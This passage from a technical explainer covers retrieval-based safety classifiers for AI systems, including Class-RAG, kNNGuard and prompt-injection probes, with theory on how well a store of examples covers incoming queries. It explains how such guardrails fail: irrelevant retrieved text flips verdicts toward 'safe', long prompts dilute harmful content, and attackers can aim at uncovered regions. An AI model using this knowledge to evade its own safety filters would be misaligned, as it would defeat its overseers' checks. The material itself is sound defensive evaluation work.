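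The system scored 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts and 0.917 on UD, another set with similar prompts, but only 0.229 on I2P++. I2P++ combines 4,703 unsafe prompts for image generators with about 25,000 ordinary photo captions, so a random ranking would score about 0.16. Testing on CoPro alone would not have revealed this failure.

Without changing the model, they then added as many as 1,691 examples from parts of I2P++ and UD kept separate from the test prompts. The table gives the I2P++ scores for unaltered prompts and the average over nine versions of the test, eight of which disguised the text with typos, extra spaces or similar changes.

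| Examples available | Unaltered prompts | Average of nine versions |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 0.377 | 0.303 |
| Original store | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| Original store + 212 matching examples | 0.548 | 0.501 |
| Original store + 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 |
| Original store + 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 |
| Original store + 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 |

One table in the paper gives the last average as 0.912, but its nine rows average about 0.68, consistent with the 0.677 given elsewhere.

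The first 212 examples produced 60% of the total gain in the average score. Chen and colleagues chose them by clustering, so they were spread across the new kinds of input. With the full store, retrieving one "safe" and one "unsafe" example per query gave an average score of 0.632, and retrieving eight per query gave 0.721. A few well-chosen examples can therefore help a lot. But these examples came from the same sources as the test prompts, so an operator can expect such gains only after finding out what kind of input the store is missing.

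The top two rows show that the average score was better with no examples in the prompt (0.303) than with examples retrieved from the original store (0.235). Using no examples was better in all nine versions of the test. On UD, the averages were 0.932 without examples and 0.914 with the original store. The irrelevant examples made the model's judgment worse, since the scores would have been about equal if the examples had simply lost their influence.

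One possible reason is that the model's attention to the examples cannot fall to zero. The model may also have learned to rely on whatever examples it received, because it was tuned on prompts whose retrieved examples came from the same collection as the query. In either case, leaving out distant examples would be better than including them. This result covers only one model and one unsuitable store, and a score of 0.303 is too low for the model to work alone. A second Llama 3 classifier, which Chen and colleagues tuned without retrieved examples, averaged just 0.141.

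### When the labels contradict the training

Chen and colleagues also tested the model with examples that were relevant but wrong. They reversed every label in the original store, removed the explanations and ran the CoPro test again. The model's verdict changed on 99.49% of the prompts that were actually safe, but on only 12.29% of those that were actually unsafe.

Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they say made the model remember unsafe content. Their tuning on CoPro may have contributed, because it taught the model to recognize the same kinds of unsafe prompts. The results also fit a simpler description, in which the model usually answers "unsafe" if either the examples or its own judgment supports that answer.

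An operator who uses the store to correct mistakes should be able to block something the model currently allows by adding "unsafe" examples, but adding "safe" examples may do little to stop the model from refusing something it has learned to treat as dangerous. Chen and colleagues list this weakness as a problem for future work. However, most of the unsafe prompts in the test were presumably clear cases, and a borderline request that the model refuses by mistake may be easier to correct. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, where the request was borderline, changing the labels reversed the decision every time.

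For the bank's ransom note, a model like this might refuse despite three "allow" examples. That protection comes from training and covers only what the model was trained to treat as dangerous. It would not help with a rule specific to the bank, such as asking for a death certificate before discussing a dead customer's account.

### Unrelated text can change a verdict

Retrieved text can change a model's judgment even if it contains no labels. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails, which check whether a request or a response is safe. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The passages did not make the requests less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

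When the guardrails judged requests, 10.9% of their verdicts changed on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across models. About 72% of these changes were from right to wrong, and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. When they judged responses, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. She et al. checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

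These passages came from a search for text related to the request. To see whether that mattered, She and colleagues repeated the test with random passages. For requests, random passages changed fewer verdicts in three of the five models but more in the other two. For responses, they changed slightly fewer verdicts in four of the five. A single passage changed a substantial number of verdicts, and adding more had only a small further effect.

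The harmless text seemed to push the verdicts toward "safe". On 1,569 safe requests that resemble harmful ones, it changed about 14% of the verdicts, often correcting a false alarm, and only a third of the changes were from right to wrong. This is the opposite of the flipped-label test, where Class-RAG leaned toward "unsafe", so an operator can't assume that irrelevant text makes a guardrail more cautious.

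Simple remedies helped little. More reasoning before the verdict reduced the rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses in the one model where She and colleagues could test it fully. Telling models to ignore the retrieved passages reduced the number of changes in several of them. But in four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes to request verdicts went from right to wrong.

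Unlike encyclopedia passages, labeled examples are meant to affect the verdict. Still, the result suggests that a few harmless but irrelevant "allow" examples could make a dangerous request look safer, even if the model does not copy their labels.

### Compare verdicts with and without the examples

An operator can measure these effects by running the same queries through the model three times, once with the retrieved examples, once with no examples, and once with random examples from the store. The share of verdicts that differ between two runs shows how much the examples matter, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It is best to calculate this share separately for queries with near and distant neighbors, and to turn off the model's random sampling so that chance doesn't cause differences.

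The bank needs correct answers to find out whether the examples help. Suppose it has 200 distant queries with known answers. Without examples, the model gets 150 right. With retrieved examples, it gets 138 right, because 10 wrong answers become right and 22 right ones become wrong. If the examples did not affect accuracy, the 32 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This result is fair evidence that the bank should leave the examples out for such queries, though a larger sample would make the decision safer.

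## Estimate how well the store covers the expected queries

A neighbor distance describes only one query. Before putting a store into use, an operator also needs to know how often queries will land far from its examples and how much a larger store would help. Both depend on two probability distributions, P for the stored examples and Q for the queries. The theory assumes covariate shift, which means that P and Q may differ but the right answer to a given query is the same under both. It bounds the squared error averaged over queries from Q, using several measures of the mismatch between P and Q. These measures differ mainly in how they treat regions where stored examples are rare.

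### Averaging the scarcity of neighbors

Suppose the system averages the labels of all stored examples within a distance h of the query. If P(ball) is the probability that a new stored example lands that close, a store of n examples has about n·P(ball) of them there, and the noise term of the error bound is about σ²/(n·P(ball)). Averaged over the queries, this is σ²/n times

ρ(h) = average over Q of 1/P(ball of radius h around the query).

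Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, introduced this measure. Trottner extends their error bound to stored examples that arrive in sequence and depend on one another:

average squared error ≤ L²·h^(2β) + C·(σ² + average of f²)·ρ(h)/n.

The constant C grows with the dependence between successive examples. The average of f² comes from Trottner's default score of 0 for uncovered queries.

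A few badly covered queries can dominate ρ. Suppose 90% of queries each have 10% of the stored examples within h, and the other 10% fall in one region that holds 0.01% of the examples. Then ρ = 0.9/0.1 + 0.1/0.0001 = 1,009, and the badly covered queries account for 99% of it. A store of 10,000 examples has about one in that region. Doubling the whole store would halve the noise term, but adding nine examples in that region would cut the noise term by 89%. This fits the Class-RAG experiment, where the first 212 well-chosen examples produced most of the gain.

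The rate of improvement depends on how fast ρ grows as h shrinks. If the inputs are bounded and ρ(h) grows no faster than h^(−α), the best choice of h gives an average squared error proportional to

n^(−2β/(2β+α)).

This is the classical rate with α in place of the dimension d. Without mismatch, α is at most d. A larger α means slower improvement. When queries concentrate where the store is densest, α can be below d, which makes improvement faster than the classical rate.

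Trottner's bound also implies that, with β = 1, d = 2 and α = 4, n examples from P are about as useful as n^(2/3) labeled queries from Q, if we ignore constants. A store of 40,000 examples would then be about as useful as 1,170 labeled queries from the actual traffic.

The calculation is easier when inputs fall into a fixed list of kinds. For this case, Trottner defines the effective sample size as the number of examples from P divided by the largest ratio of any kind's share of the queries to its share of the store. Suppose questions about a dead customer's account make up one in 100 of the bank's queries but one in 10,000 of its stored requests. The ratio is 100, and if no other kind has a higher one, 40,000 stored requests count as 400.

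### Comparing the distributions at the worst location

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, compare P and Q around every possible query instead of averaging. Their transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(ball of radius r) ≥ C·r^γ·Q(ball of radius r)

around every point that queries can reach, for every radius r. Distances are scaled so that no two inputs are more than 1 apart. An exponent of 0 means that P gives every neighborhood at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Q gives it. A larger exponent means that stored examples can become scarce more quickly as the neighborhood shrinks.

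The exponent depends on whether the stored examples or the queries vary in more dimensions. If the stored examples vary in ten dimensions and the queries in only six of those, the exponent is 10 − 6 = 4. If the queries vary in all ten and the stored examples in only six, it is infinite, because the store leaves most of the queries' region empty. A general assistant therefore needs a store of varied requests, which can also serve a specialized assistant.

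Dividing the inequality through and averaging over Q shows that α is at most γ + d when the transfer exponent is γ, though it can be smaller. For example, if inputs lie between −1 and 1, queries are uniform, and the density of stored examples is proportional to x², there are very few examples near 0. The transfer exponent is 2, so α could be as high as 3, but it is actually 2 because few queries fall very close to 0. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes four times as many examples under the average measure and 5.7 times as many under the worst-location measure. Pathak and colleagues likewise describe their measure as finer-grained and say it gives a sharper rate.

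Kpotufe and Martinet also prove lower bounds on any classifier's error that hold even if the classifier knows P and Q exactly. An operator who logs millions of unlabeled queries can see where labels are missing, but still needs the labels. Kpotufe and Martinet extend an existing procedure to request labels for queries only when those labels would help, without knowing the transfer exponent in advance.

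### The transfer function

Both measures can become infinite when the inputs are unbounded. In one dimension, P(ball) is about 2h·p(x), where p is the density of the stored examples. If Q equals P, averaging 1/(2h·p(x)) over Q cancels the density and leaves the integral of 1/(2h) over an infinite line, so ρ is infinite even though there is no mismatch. The transfer exponent is infinite whenever Q has a heavier tail than P, meaning that extreme inputs are more common among the queries than in the store.

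*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* avoids this problem with the transfer function,

T(γ) = average over Q of p(x)^(−γ).

Queries in regions where p is small make T large, and raising γ gives them more weight. Let γ* be the supremum of the values of γ for which T is finite; T may be infinite at γ* itself. A larger γ* indicates better coverage.

| Stored examples and queries, in one dimension | Transfer exponent | α | γ* |
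|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Store density proportional to x², queries uniform | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Both unbounded with power-law tails, heavier for the queries | ∞ | ∞ | Between 0 and 1 |
| Some queries fall where P has no mass | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

For a store drawn only from P, the 2026 theorem shows that the average squared error falls, up to logarithmic factors, like

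n^(−min(γ*, s)), where s = 2β/(2β+d).

With a good choice of k, the squared error at a query x is about [n·p(x)]^(−s), which is the classical rate with n replaced by the local density of examples, n·p(x). Because f is bounded, the error also can't exceed some constant, which we can set to 1. If z = 1/(n·p(x)), the error is at most the smaller of 1 and z^s, which never exceeds z^γ for any γ between 0 and s. Averaging z^γ over Q gives n^(−γ)·T(γ). The best guarantee uses the largest γ that is no more than s and keeps T finite.

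The full theorem requires the right score to be bounded and satisfy the smoothness condition. The stored examples must be independent draws, and the label noise must rarely be extreme and have the same distribution everywhere. A refusal filter's noise varies across requests because reviewers disagree more about borderline ones, but that probably matters little, since labels of 0 and 1 keep the noise bounded.

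The conditions on P and Q are harder to meet. Both need bounded densities, which rules out exact duplicates and vectors that lie on a surface of lower dimension. For each distribution, the probability within distance r of any point x in its range must also be within a constant factor of the density at x times r^d, for every r up to 1. Uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions satisfy this local mass condition, but Gaussians and the store whose density is proportional to x² do not. For that store, the paper cites a separate result in which the best exponent is 3/5 when β = 1, although γ* alone would give 1/2. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what slows improvement than for predicting the exact rate for a real encoder.

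### A worked example with heavy tails

Pareto distributions make the effect of rare inputs easy to calculate. Suppose each input is a single number x ≥ 0 that measures how unusual a request is. The share of stored examples beyond x is (1 + x)^(−a), and the share of queries beyond x is (1 + x)^(−b). A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The store's density is p(x) = a·(1 + x)^(−(a+1)), so

T(γ) = b·a^(−γ) × the integral of (1 + x)^(γ(a+1) − b − 1) from 0 to infinity.

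The integral is finite only if γ(a + 1) is less than b, which gives γ* = b/(a + 1).

With β = 1 and d = 1, s is 2/3. If a = b = 3, there is no mismatch, γ* is 3/4, and the exponent is 2/3. Halving the squared error then takes about 2.8 times as many examples (2^(3/2)). If a = 9 and b = 1, γ* is only 1/10, and halving the squared error takes 1,024 times as many (2^10).

The difference comes from the tails. With a = 9 and b = 1, one query in ten lies beyond x = 9, but only one stored example in a billion does. In a store of 40,000, about 28% of queries land where there is less than one stored example per unit of distance. Increasing the store to 40 million only reduces that share to 14%. With a = b = 3, the share is below 0.02% in a store of 40,000.

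Labeled queries help far more here because they come from Q, so they are most common where queries are most common. Thirteen of them would leave about 28% of queries in sparse regions, roughly the same share as 40,000 examples from P. For a store made only of labeled queries, the exponent in this example is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many. Real mismatches are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why an operator should label some of the traffic before adding more examples from P.

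If Q puts mass on a region where P has none, p(x) is 0 there. T is then infinite for every γ above 0, so γ* is 0 and the guaranteed error does not fall with n. This happens because the bump argument from the single-query bound applies throughout that region. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024) note in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* that in the extreme case, where P and Q have no region in common, the error stays above a constant however large the store is.

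However, γ* does not measure how many queries are affected. It is 0 whether one query in a million falls in the empty region or half of them do. In the first case, the effect on the average error is negligible, although the system may still fail badly on that one query.

### Let k vary with location

Part of the loss in sparse regions comes from using the same k everywhere, since a k that suits dense regions brings in distant examples elsewhere. Zamolodtchikov and Hang, like Kpotufe, therefore choose k separately for each query. They first estimate the local density of examples from the distance R to the ℓ-th neighbor, with ℓ close to the natural logarithm of n, and then set

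k ≈ (log n)^(d/(2β+d)) · (ℓ/R^d)^(2β/(2β+d)),

but never less than log n or more than n.

With n = 40,000, ℓ = 11, β = d = 1 and the rule's adjustable constant set to 1, a query whose 11th neighbor is 0.01 away gets k = 234. If the density stays constant around the query, those neighbors extend to a distance of about 0.2. A query whose 11th neighbor is 1 away gets the minimum, k = 11. Also assuming constant density, 234 neighbors would extend to a distance of about 21 from this query.

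Zamolodtchikov and Hang's guarantee has an exponent of min(γ, s) when k varies and min(γ/(γ + 1), s) when k is fixed, for any γ below γ*. The table uses γ* itself, since γ can be arbitrarily close to it.

| Store tail a | Query tail b | γ* | Examples needed to halve the squared error, k varies | Same, k fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.8 times | 5.0 times |
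| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 16 times | 32 times |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2,048 times |

Varying k helps in every row but does not remove the effect of a severe mismatch. It keeps the system from averaging over unnecessarily distant examples, but it can't bring the nearest one closer. A moderate mismatch doesn't always slow improvement. For exponential tails with β = d = 1, improvement stays at its fastest rate as long as the queries' tail stretches less than 1.5 times as far as the store's.

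The rule requires β and d, but not P, Q or γ*. For a text encoder, d would have to be the local intrinsic dimension, which is hard to estimate for a single query.

### When a fixed formula does better

A parametric model uses all the data to fit a formula, such as a straight line, with a fixed number of unknowns, so it can make predictions where there are no nearby examples. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) compares linear regression with the Nadaraya-Watson estimate on the curve y = 2x + 0.3·sin(3πx/2), with noise added. The training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the test inputs between 1 and 1.4. With either 100 or 500 training points, the Nadaraya-Watson estimate varied much more beyond 1 than linear regression did.

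Even without noise, the local average would do worse than a straight line at the far end. The curve reaches 1.7 at x = 1 and about 2.9 at x = 1.4. A local average can't exceed the largest stored value, so at x = 1.4 it would be at least 1.2 too low. The straight line that best fits the curve between 0 and 1 gives 2.4 there, which is about 0.5 too low.

The line is also wrong inside the data. At x = 0, it gives 0.34 instead of the correct 0, and more data would not fix this because the curve is not straight. The local average keeps improving there as the store grows. A parametric model is less affected by covariate shift if its formula is right or nearly right, but the stored labels don't guarantee that the formula holds beyond them. A simple formula is particularly hard to justify for "allow" and "refuse".

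Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Each approach estimates the distribution of possible outcomes, and their system considers only distributions close to both estimates. It then picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss across those distributions. The allowed distance from each estimate depends on the query, so the local estimate can count for less where it has few examples. If the two estimates are too far apart, no distribution is close enough to both, and the operator has to widen the limits. Wang and colleagues report strong results on income prediction and investment portfolios, where losses are numerical. A behavior control would need a comparable loss for each wrong answer.

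### What an operator can estimate from logs

γ* depends on the rarest inputs, so an operator can't calculate it from a finite sample. Estimating the share of logged queries whose neighbor distance exceeds a chosen limit is much easier. If 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen queries are beyond the limit, the share is 3%, plus or minus about 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. If none of the 2,000 are beyond it, the share is probably below 0.15%. As in the earlier distance checks, the queries should be recent and absent from the store.

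Repeating the measurement with random subsets of the store, of different sizes, shows whether more examples of the same kind would help. Suppose 12% of queries exceed the limit with 10,000 examples, 9% with 20,000 and 6.75% with 40,000. Each doubling reduces the share of uncovered queries by a quarter. If that trend continued, halving the share would take about 5.3 times as many examples. If the share stopped falling at 6%, the remaining queries would probably be in regions that the current source of examples doesn't cover.

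Counting the stored examples within h of each query gives a practical version of the measure from Pathak and colleagues. Suppose 90% of queries have 400 such examples, 9% have four and 1% have none. With σ² = 0.09, the noise term is 0.09/400 for the best-covered queries and 0.09/4 for the next group. For the last group, a default score of 0.5 limits the squared error to 0.25. The average is

0.9 × 0.000225 + 0.09 × 0.0225 + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0047,

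before adding the bias term for the covered queries. More than half of this total comes from the 1% of queries with no example in reach.

The logs can also help estimate an average answer, such as the share of queries that reviewers would refuse. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, gives each unlabeled query the label of its nearest stored example and averages the results. One neighbor is enough because the noise averages out over many queries. The method works for Gaussians and for data on curved surfaces, which the transfer-function theorem excludes. It requires γ* to be at least 1/2, which in many cases allows the queries to have a heavier tail than the store, as long as the tail is less than twice as heavy.

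Viel's estimate counts a query as 0 if its neighbors are too far away, because distant examples give no relevant information about it. If 0 means "allow", the estimated refusal rate will be too low when the store leaves many harmful queries uncovered, so an operator should report the share of uncovered queries alongside the estimate. Individual answers can also be wrong even when the estimated average is accurate.

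### What the logs cannot show

A sample of past queries provides little information about kinds of query that are very rare or have not yet occurred. If one query in 100,000 concerns a topic absent from the store, a sample of 2,000 has a 98% chance of containing no queries on that topic. When the bank adds a new product, earlier logs won't contain customers' questions about it, so they can't be used to estimate how well the store covers those questions.

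If 0.1% of ordinary traffic is uncovered, the average error over Q may still be low, but an attacker who discovers the uncovered region can send every request there. For attackers, the relevant figure is therefore the error at the worst query they can find, not the average over Q.

All these measures also assume no concept shift, which neighbor distances can't detect. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a country where spouses may see each other's balances. "What is my wife's balance?" would still exactly match a stored request labeled "refuse", but the right label there would be "allow". To detect the shift, the bank could ask local reviewers to label a sample of well-covered queries and compare their labels with the stored ones.

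The answers can also stop agreeing because the encoder discards information. In the theory, the input is the encoder's vector, so the right score for a vector is an average over all the texts that produce it. The standard kNNGuard encoder gives the same vector to any two documents with the same first 256 tokens. Suppose that when the operator built the store, 1% of the documents with a certain harmless 256-token opening contained a harmful request after it, and that 30% do now. The right refusal score for that vector has risen from 0.01 to 0.30, although the right answer to each document has not changed.

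## Test on kinds of input the store lacks

To find out how the system will treat kinds of query missing from the logs, an operator can remove one kind of input from the store and test the system on that kind. The usual test splits the labeled examples at random, which leaves examples of every kind in the store.

### Why a random split flatters the system

Collections of prompts contain many near copies, such as one request with different names in it or a dozen questions about the same document. Suppose the operator holds out a random 20% of the examples for testing, and one test item belongs to a family of m near copies. The chance that at least one of its relatives stays in the store is

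1 − 0.2^(m−1).

Suppose a random split puts 80% of the examples in the store and holds out the rest for testing. The chance that a test item has at least one near copy in the store is 80% if it belongs to a pair and 99.8% if it belongs to a family of five. If most families are that large, nearly every test item has a very close neighbor in the store, and the test mostly measures how well the system handles near copies.

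Suppose the system is right on 99% of queries that have a near copy in the store and on 60% of the others. With families of five, the accuracy measured on the random split is almost 99%. If 30% of real queries have no near copy, the actual accuracy is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this kind of gap for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. The experiments used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Three other language models had gaps of 8 to 16.5 points. The gap also varied between datasets. With Llama, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5%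 to 69.1% on another.

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, which may partly explain the gap, because any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was also large, at 12.5 points, on a group of datasets that contain both classes.

Like Fomin's trained classifiers, a nearest-neighbor vote can benefit when test prompts come from the same dataset as the stored examples, because prompts from one dataset tend to lie close together. On the held-out datasets, a training-free baseline that classifies by distance was 5.8 points less accurate than the trained classifier.

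### Hold out whole kinds of input

A better test starts by sorting the labeled examples into groups the store might one day lack, such as topics, lengths, languages, sources or months. If the examples have no group labels, the operator can cluster the encoder's vectors to form groups. The operator then removes one group from the store, uses its members as queries, and repeats this for every group.

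Test items must not be near copies of stored examples. In one dataset from Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, many questions shared a source passage, so Ronchetti excluded every test item whose passage or question also appeared in the store. In another dataset, Ronchetti removed test prompts whose first 200 characters matched those of a stored prompt.

This test takes little compute with a retrieval system because the search only has to skip the held-out group's examples, whereas a trained classifier must be retrained for each group. However, the operator must also recompute anything that depends on the store, such as similarity thresholds and scale factors, because the old values still contain information about the missing group.

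The choice of which groups to hold out determines how hard the test is. Holding out the latest month comes closest to ordinary use. Holding out clusters is harder because it removes the nearest examples. Holding out a language or length shows whether the system handles that particular change, but only if the rest of the store has no examples of that language or length.

For each held-out query, the operator records the neighbor distance and whether the answer was right. Suppose the bank does this for 1,000 requests and also measures the neighbor distances of its recent traffic.

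| Distance to nearest stored example | Held-out requests | Wrong answers | Error | Share of recent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 70% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 7% |
| Above 0.6 | 100 | 38 | 38% | 3% |

The error rate over all the held-out requests is 9.1%, but this figure depends on how many distant requests the bank includes. Weighting each row by its share of the traffic gives 4.6%. An attacker who sends only distant requests would get the error rate in the bottom row, 38%, plus or minus about 10 points.

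The weighting assumes that requests at the same distance are equally hard, whichever group they come from. Plotting error rate against distance for each group tests this. If Spanish requests at a distance of 0.3 go wrong 30% of the time and English ones 5% of the time, distance alone is a poor guide to errors, and the bank has to measure Spanish separately. Harmful and harmless requests also need separate curves, because the same default for requests far from the stored examples is right for one group and wrong for the other.

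### Pair each harmful item with a harmless twin

A system can pass even a careful hold-out test for the wrong reason. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied classifiers that look for instructions an attacker has planted in material that an AI agent reads. A simple model fitted to seven numbers, which described only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from its training data. Holding out the applications did not expose this shortcut because the attacks in every application came at predictable moments and usually made the text longer.

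Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the planted text. In familiar applications, classifiers trained the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the twins. After they added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the median fell to 17%. In new applications, the median fell from 70% to 6%, but the classifiers also missed more attacks. With the added examples, they flagged 58% of the attacks written as plain text, down from 95%.

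The stored examples nearest to a query may resemble it in length or format but not in content. The operator can check for this by pairing each held-out harmful query with a harmless one of the same length and format. If the system refuses both, it is probably responding to their form. Adding some of these pairs to the store may help, as long as the encoder can distinguish the harmful query from the harmless one.

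### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

kNNGuard did well in its original tests and much worse when the prompts differed from the store in one respect, their length. Its developers, Abdelfattah and colleagues at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, presented it in July 2026. They tested it on six kinds of prompt and reported an average F1 score of 87.4%, the highest of the guardrails they compared. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number.) Building the recommended store of 100 prompts took about eight seconds, while fine-tuning the same language model on a much larger set took seven hours.

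The filter has two branches. The activation branch runs each stored prompt through an ordinary language model and saves the activations at the last token in nine layers, evenly spaced through the network. In each layer it standardizes every coordinate, subtracting the store's mean and dividing by the store's standard deviation, and then scales the vector to length 1. A new prompt goes through the same steps. The inverse-distance vote among the 13 nearest stored prompts then takes place separately in each layer. The nine layer scores combine into

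activation score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₉s₉.

The weight αⱼ of layer j is proportional to exp(Jⱼ), where Jⱼ is the squared distance between the two classes' average vectors in that layer, divided by the spread within the classes. Layers that separate the classes well therefore get more weight. But the system measures this separation on the stored prompts, so a layer with a high weight can still separate other kinds of prompt badly.

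The embedding branch applies the same vote to vectors from the sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6. kNNGuard then combines the two branches' scores, using each score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence, which reflects only how much the votes agree. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, kNNGuard uses only the score with the higher confidence, so scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.9. Otherwise it averages the scores weighted by confidence, so 0.7 and 0.35 give 0.55.

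### Short examples and long prompts

In November 2026, Ronchetti tested kNNGuard with stored prompts of at most 256 tokens and queries of up to 6,459. The two tasks were recognizing harmful content and detecting hallucinations, which here meant judging whether a passage supported the answer to a question about it. Each test group had 248 to 300 prompts. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over two language models with about 4 billion parameters each.

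| Task | Score | Short queries (up to 256 tokens) | Medium (257–1,000) | Long (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Activation branch | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Harmful content | Both branches | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Hallucinations | Activation branch | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Hallucinations | Both branches | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

On long prompts, the activation branch was hardly better than guessing at either task. For harmful content, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.501 to 0.601. The combined score fell only moderately because the embedding branch still worked, so an operator who tested only the final output might not have noticed that the activation branch had become almost useless.

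On the hallucination task, the average cosine distance to the 13 neighbors did rise, from 0.706 to 0.869 with Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.676 to 0.842 with Gemma-4-E4B. kNNGuard could therefore have raised a warning without extra computation. But the averages don't show how reliable that warning would be, because the distances of individual short and long prompts may overlap.

The hallucination result probably overstates the effect of length. The short store came entirely from one of the dataset's six collections. If most of the short test prompts came from that collection too, the near-perfect 0.994 may partly reflect a shared source, as in Fomin's experiments, and some of the decline would be due to the change of source rather than length. The harmful-content prompts all came from a single dataset, so that test is better evidence about length.

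### What went wrong

Ronchetti traces the decline to shifted activations, truncated text and a diluted signal.

The shift is a change in last-token activations as prompts get longer. Ronchetti compared the average stored prompt with a supported answer to the average test prompt of the same class. With Qwen, their cosine similarity was 0.840 for short test prompts and 0.255 for long ones. A little algebra shows why this could ruin the vote. Suppose a long prompt's standardized vector is v + c, where v reflects its content and c is a shift shared by all long prompts. Its cosine similarity to a stored example z of length 1 is

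(v·z + c·z) / |v + c|.

The term c·z ranks the stored examples in the same order for every long prompt. If c is much larger than v, this term determines the neighbors, so all long prompts get nearly the same 13 neighbors and nearly the same score. Such scores would produce an AUROC close to 0.5.

The shift does not fully explain the results, because the medium prompts were even farther from the stored average than the long prompts but had a higher AUROC (0.710 versus 0.556). The medium prompts' similarity to that average was 0.179 with Qwen and 0.063 with Gemma, compared with 0.255 and 0.248 for the long prompts.

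Truncation affects the embedding branch, whose encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. The hallucination prompts begin with the passage and end with the question and answer, which the encoder therefore missed in 61% to 66% of the medium prompts and in all the long ones. The same cutoff did not hurt performance on harmful content, because signs of harm ran through the whole text. With Qwen, the first, middle and last 256-token pieces gave AUROCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808. Truncation also kept the queries the same length as the stored examples. When Ronchetti switched to an encoder that reads the full prompt, this branch did worse on long harmful-content prompts, falling from 0.894 to 0.847 even with long examples in the store.

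Dilution happens because one vector represents the whole document. A harmful sentence among thousands of harmless tokens may have little effect on the activations at the last token, and adding long examples to the store does not increase that effect.

### What the repairs fixed

Ronchetti tried several repairs that require no training. A mixed store replaces half of the short examples with examples of more than 512 tokens, keeping the total at 100. Length-matched stores add a second set of 100 long examples with its own means, standard deviations and layer weights. Every query over 256 tokens goes to that set. Window pooling takes the activations at every 256th token, scores each position separately and averages the two highest scores. The language model computes these activations anyway, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again. The table gives the AUROC of the activation branch.

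| Store and method | Harmful content, medium | Harmful content, long | Hallucinations, medium | Hallucinations, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Mixed store | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Length-matched stores | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.607 |
| Length-matched stores and window pooling | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

For harmful content, length-matched stores recovered much of the loss, and window pooling recovered more. With both branches combined, length-matched stores raised the AUROC on long prompts from 0.721 to 0.886. Results on short prompts did not change, because those prompts still went to the original store. The mixed store gave slightly worse results on short prompts, lowering the combined score from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma. Ronchetti attributes this to standardizing short and long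 prompts together.

If two of a document's ten windows score 0.9 and 0.8 and the rest score 0.2, pooling by the average of all ten gives 0.33, but pooling by the average of the top two gives 0.85. However, top-two pooling gives longer documents more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless window had an independent 2% chance of a high score, at least two high scores would occur in 0.2% of documents with four windows and in 9% of documents with 25. The cutoff may therefore have to depend on length.

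Pooling didn't help with hallucinations. The answer comes at the end of the prompt, so activations from earlier positions contain no information about whether it is correct.

The mixed store's success on medium-length hallucination prompts is harder to explain. Ronchetti points out that these prompts fall between the lengths covered by the two length-matched stores. A 400-token prompt goes to the long store, which has no examples below 513 tokens, while the mixed store has examples from both sides of the gap. But the harmful-content stores had the same gap, and there the length-matched stores did better on medium prompts, at 0.782 compared with 0.716 for the mixed store.

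A difference in sources could account for this. The short hallucination examples came from one collection and the long ones from two others, so the mixed store covered three collections and the long store only two. If many of the medium prompts resembled the collection missing from the long store, mixing would help regardless of the examples' lengths. Repeating the test with short and long examples from the same collections would show which explanation is right. Until then, an operator who splits a store by length should make sure that each part covers all the sources and that the parts overlap in length.

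### Close neighbors that carry no information

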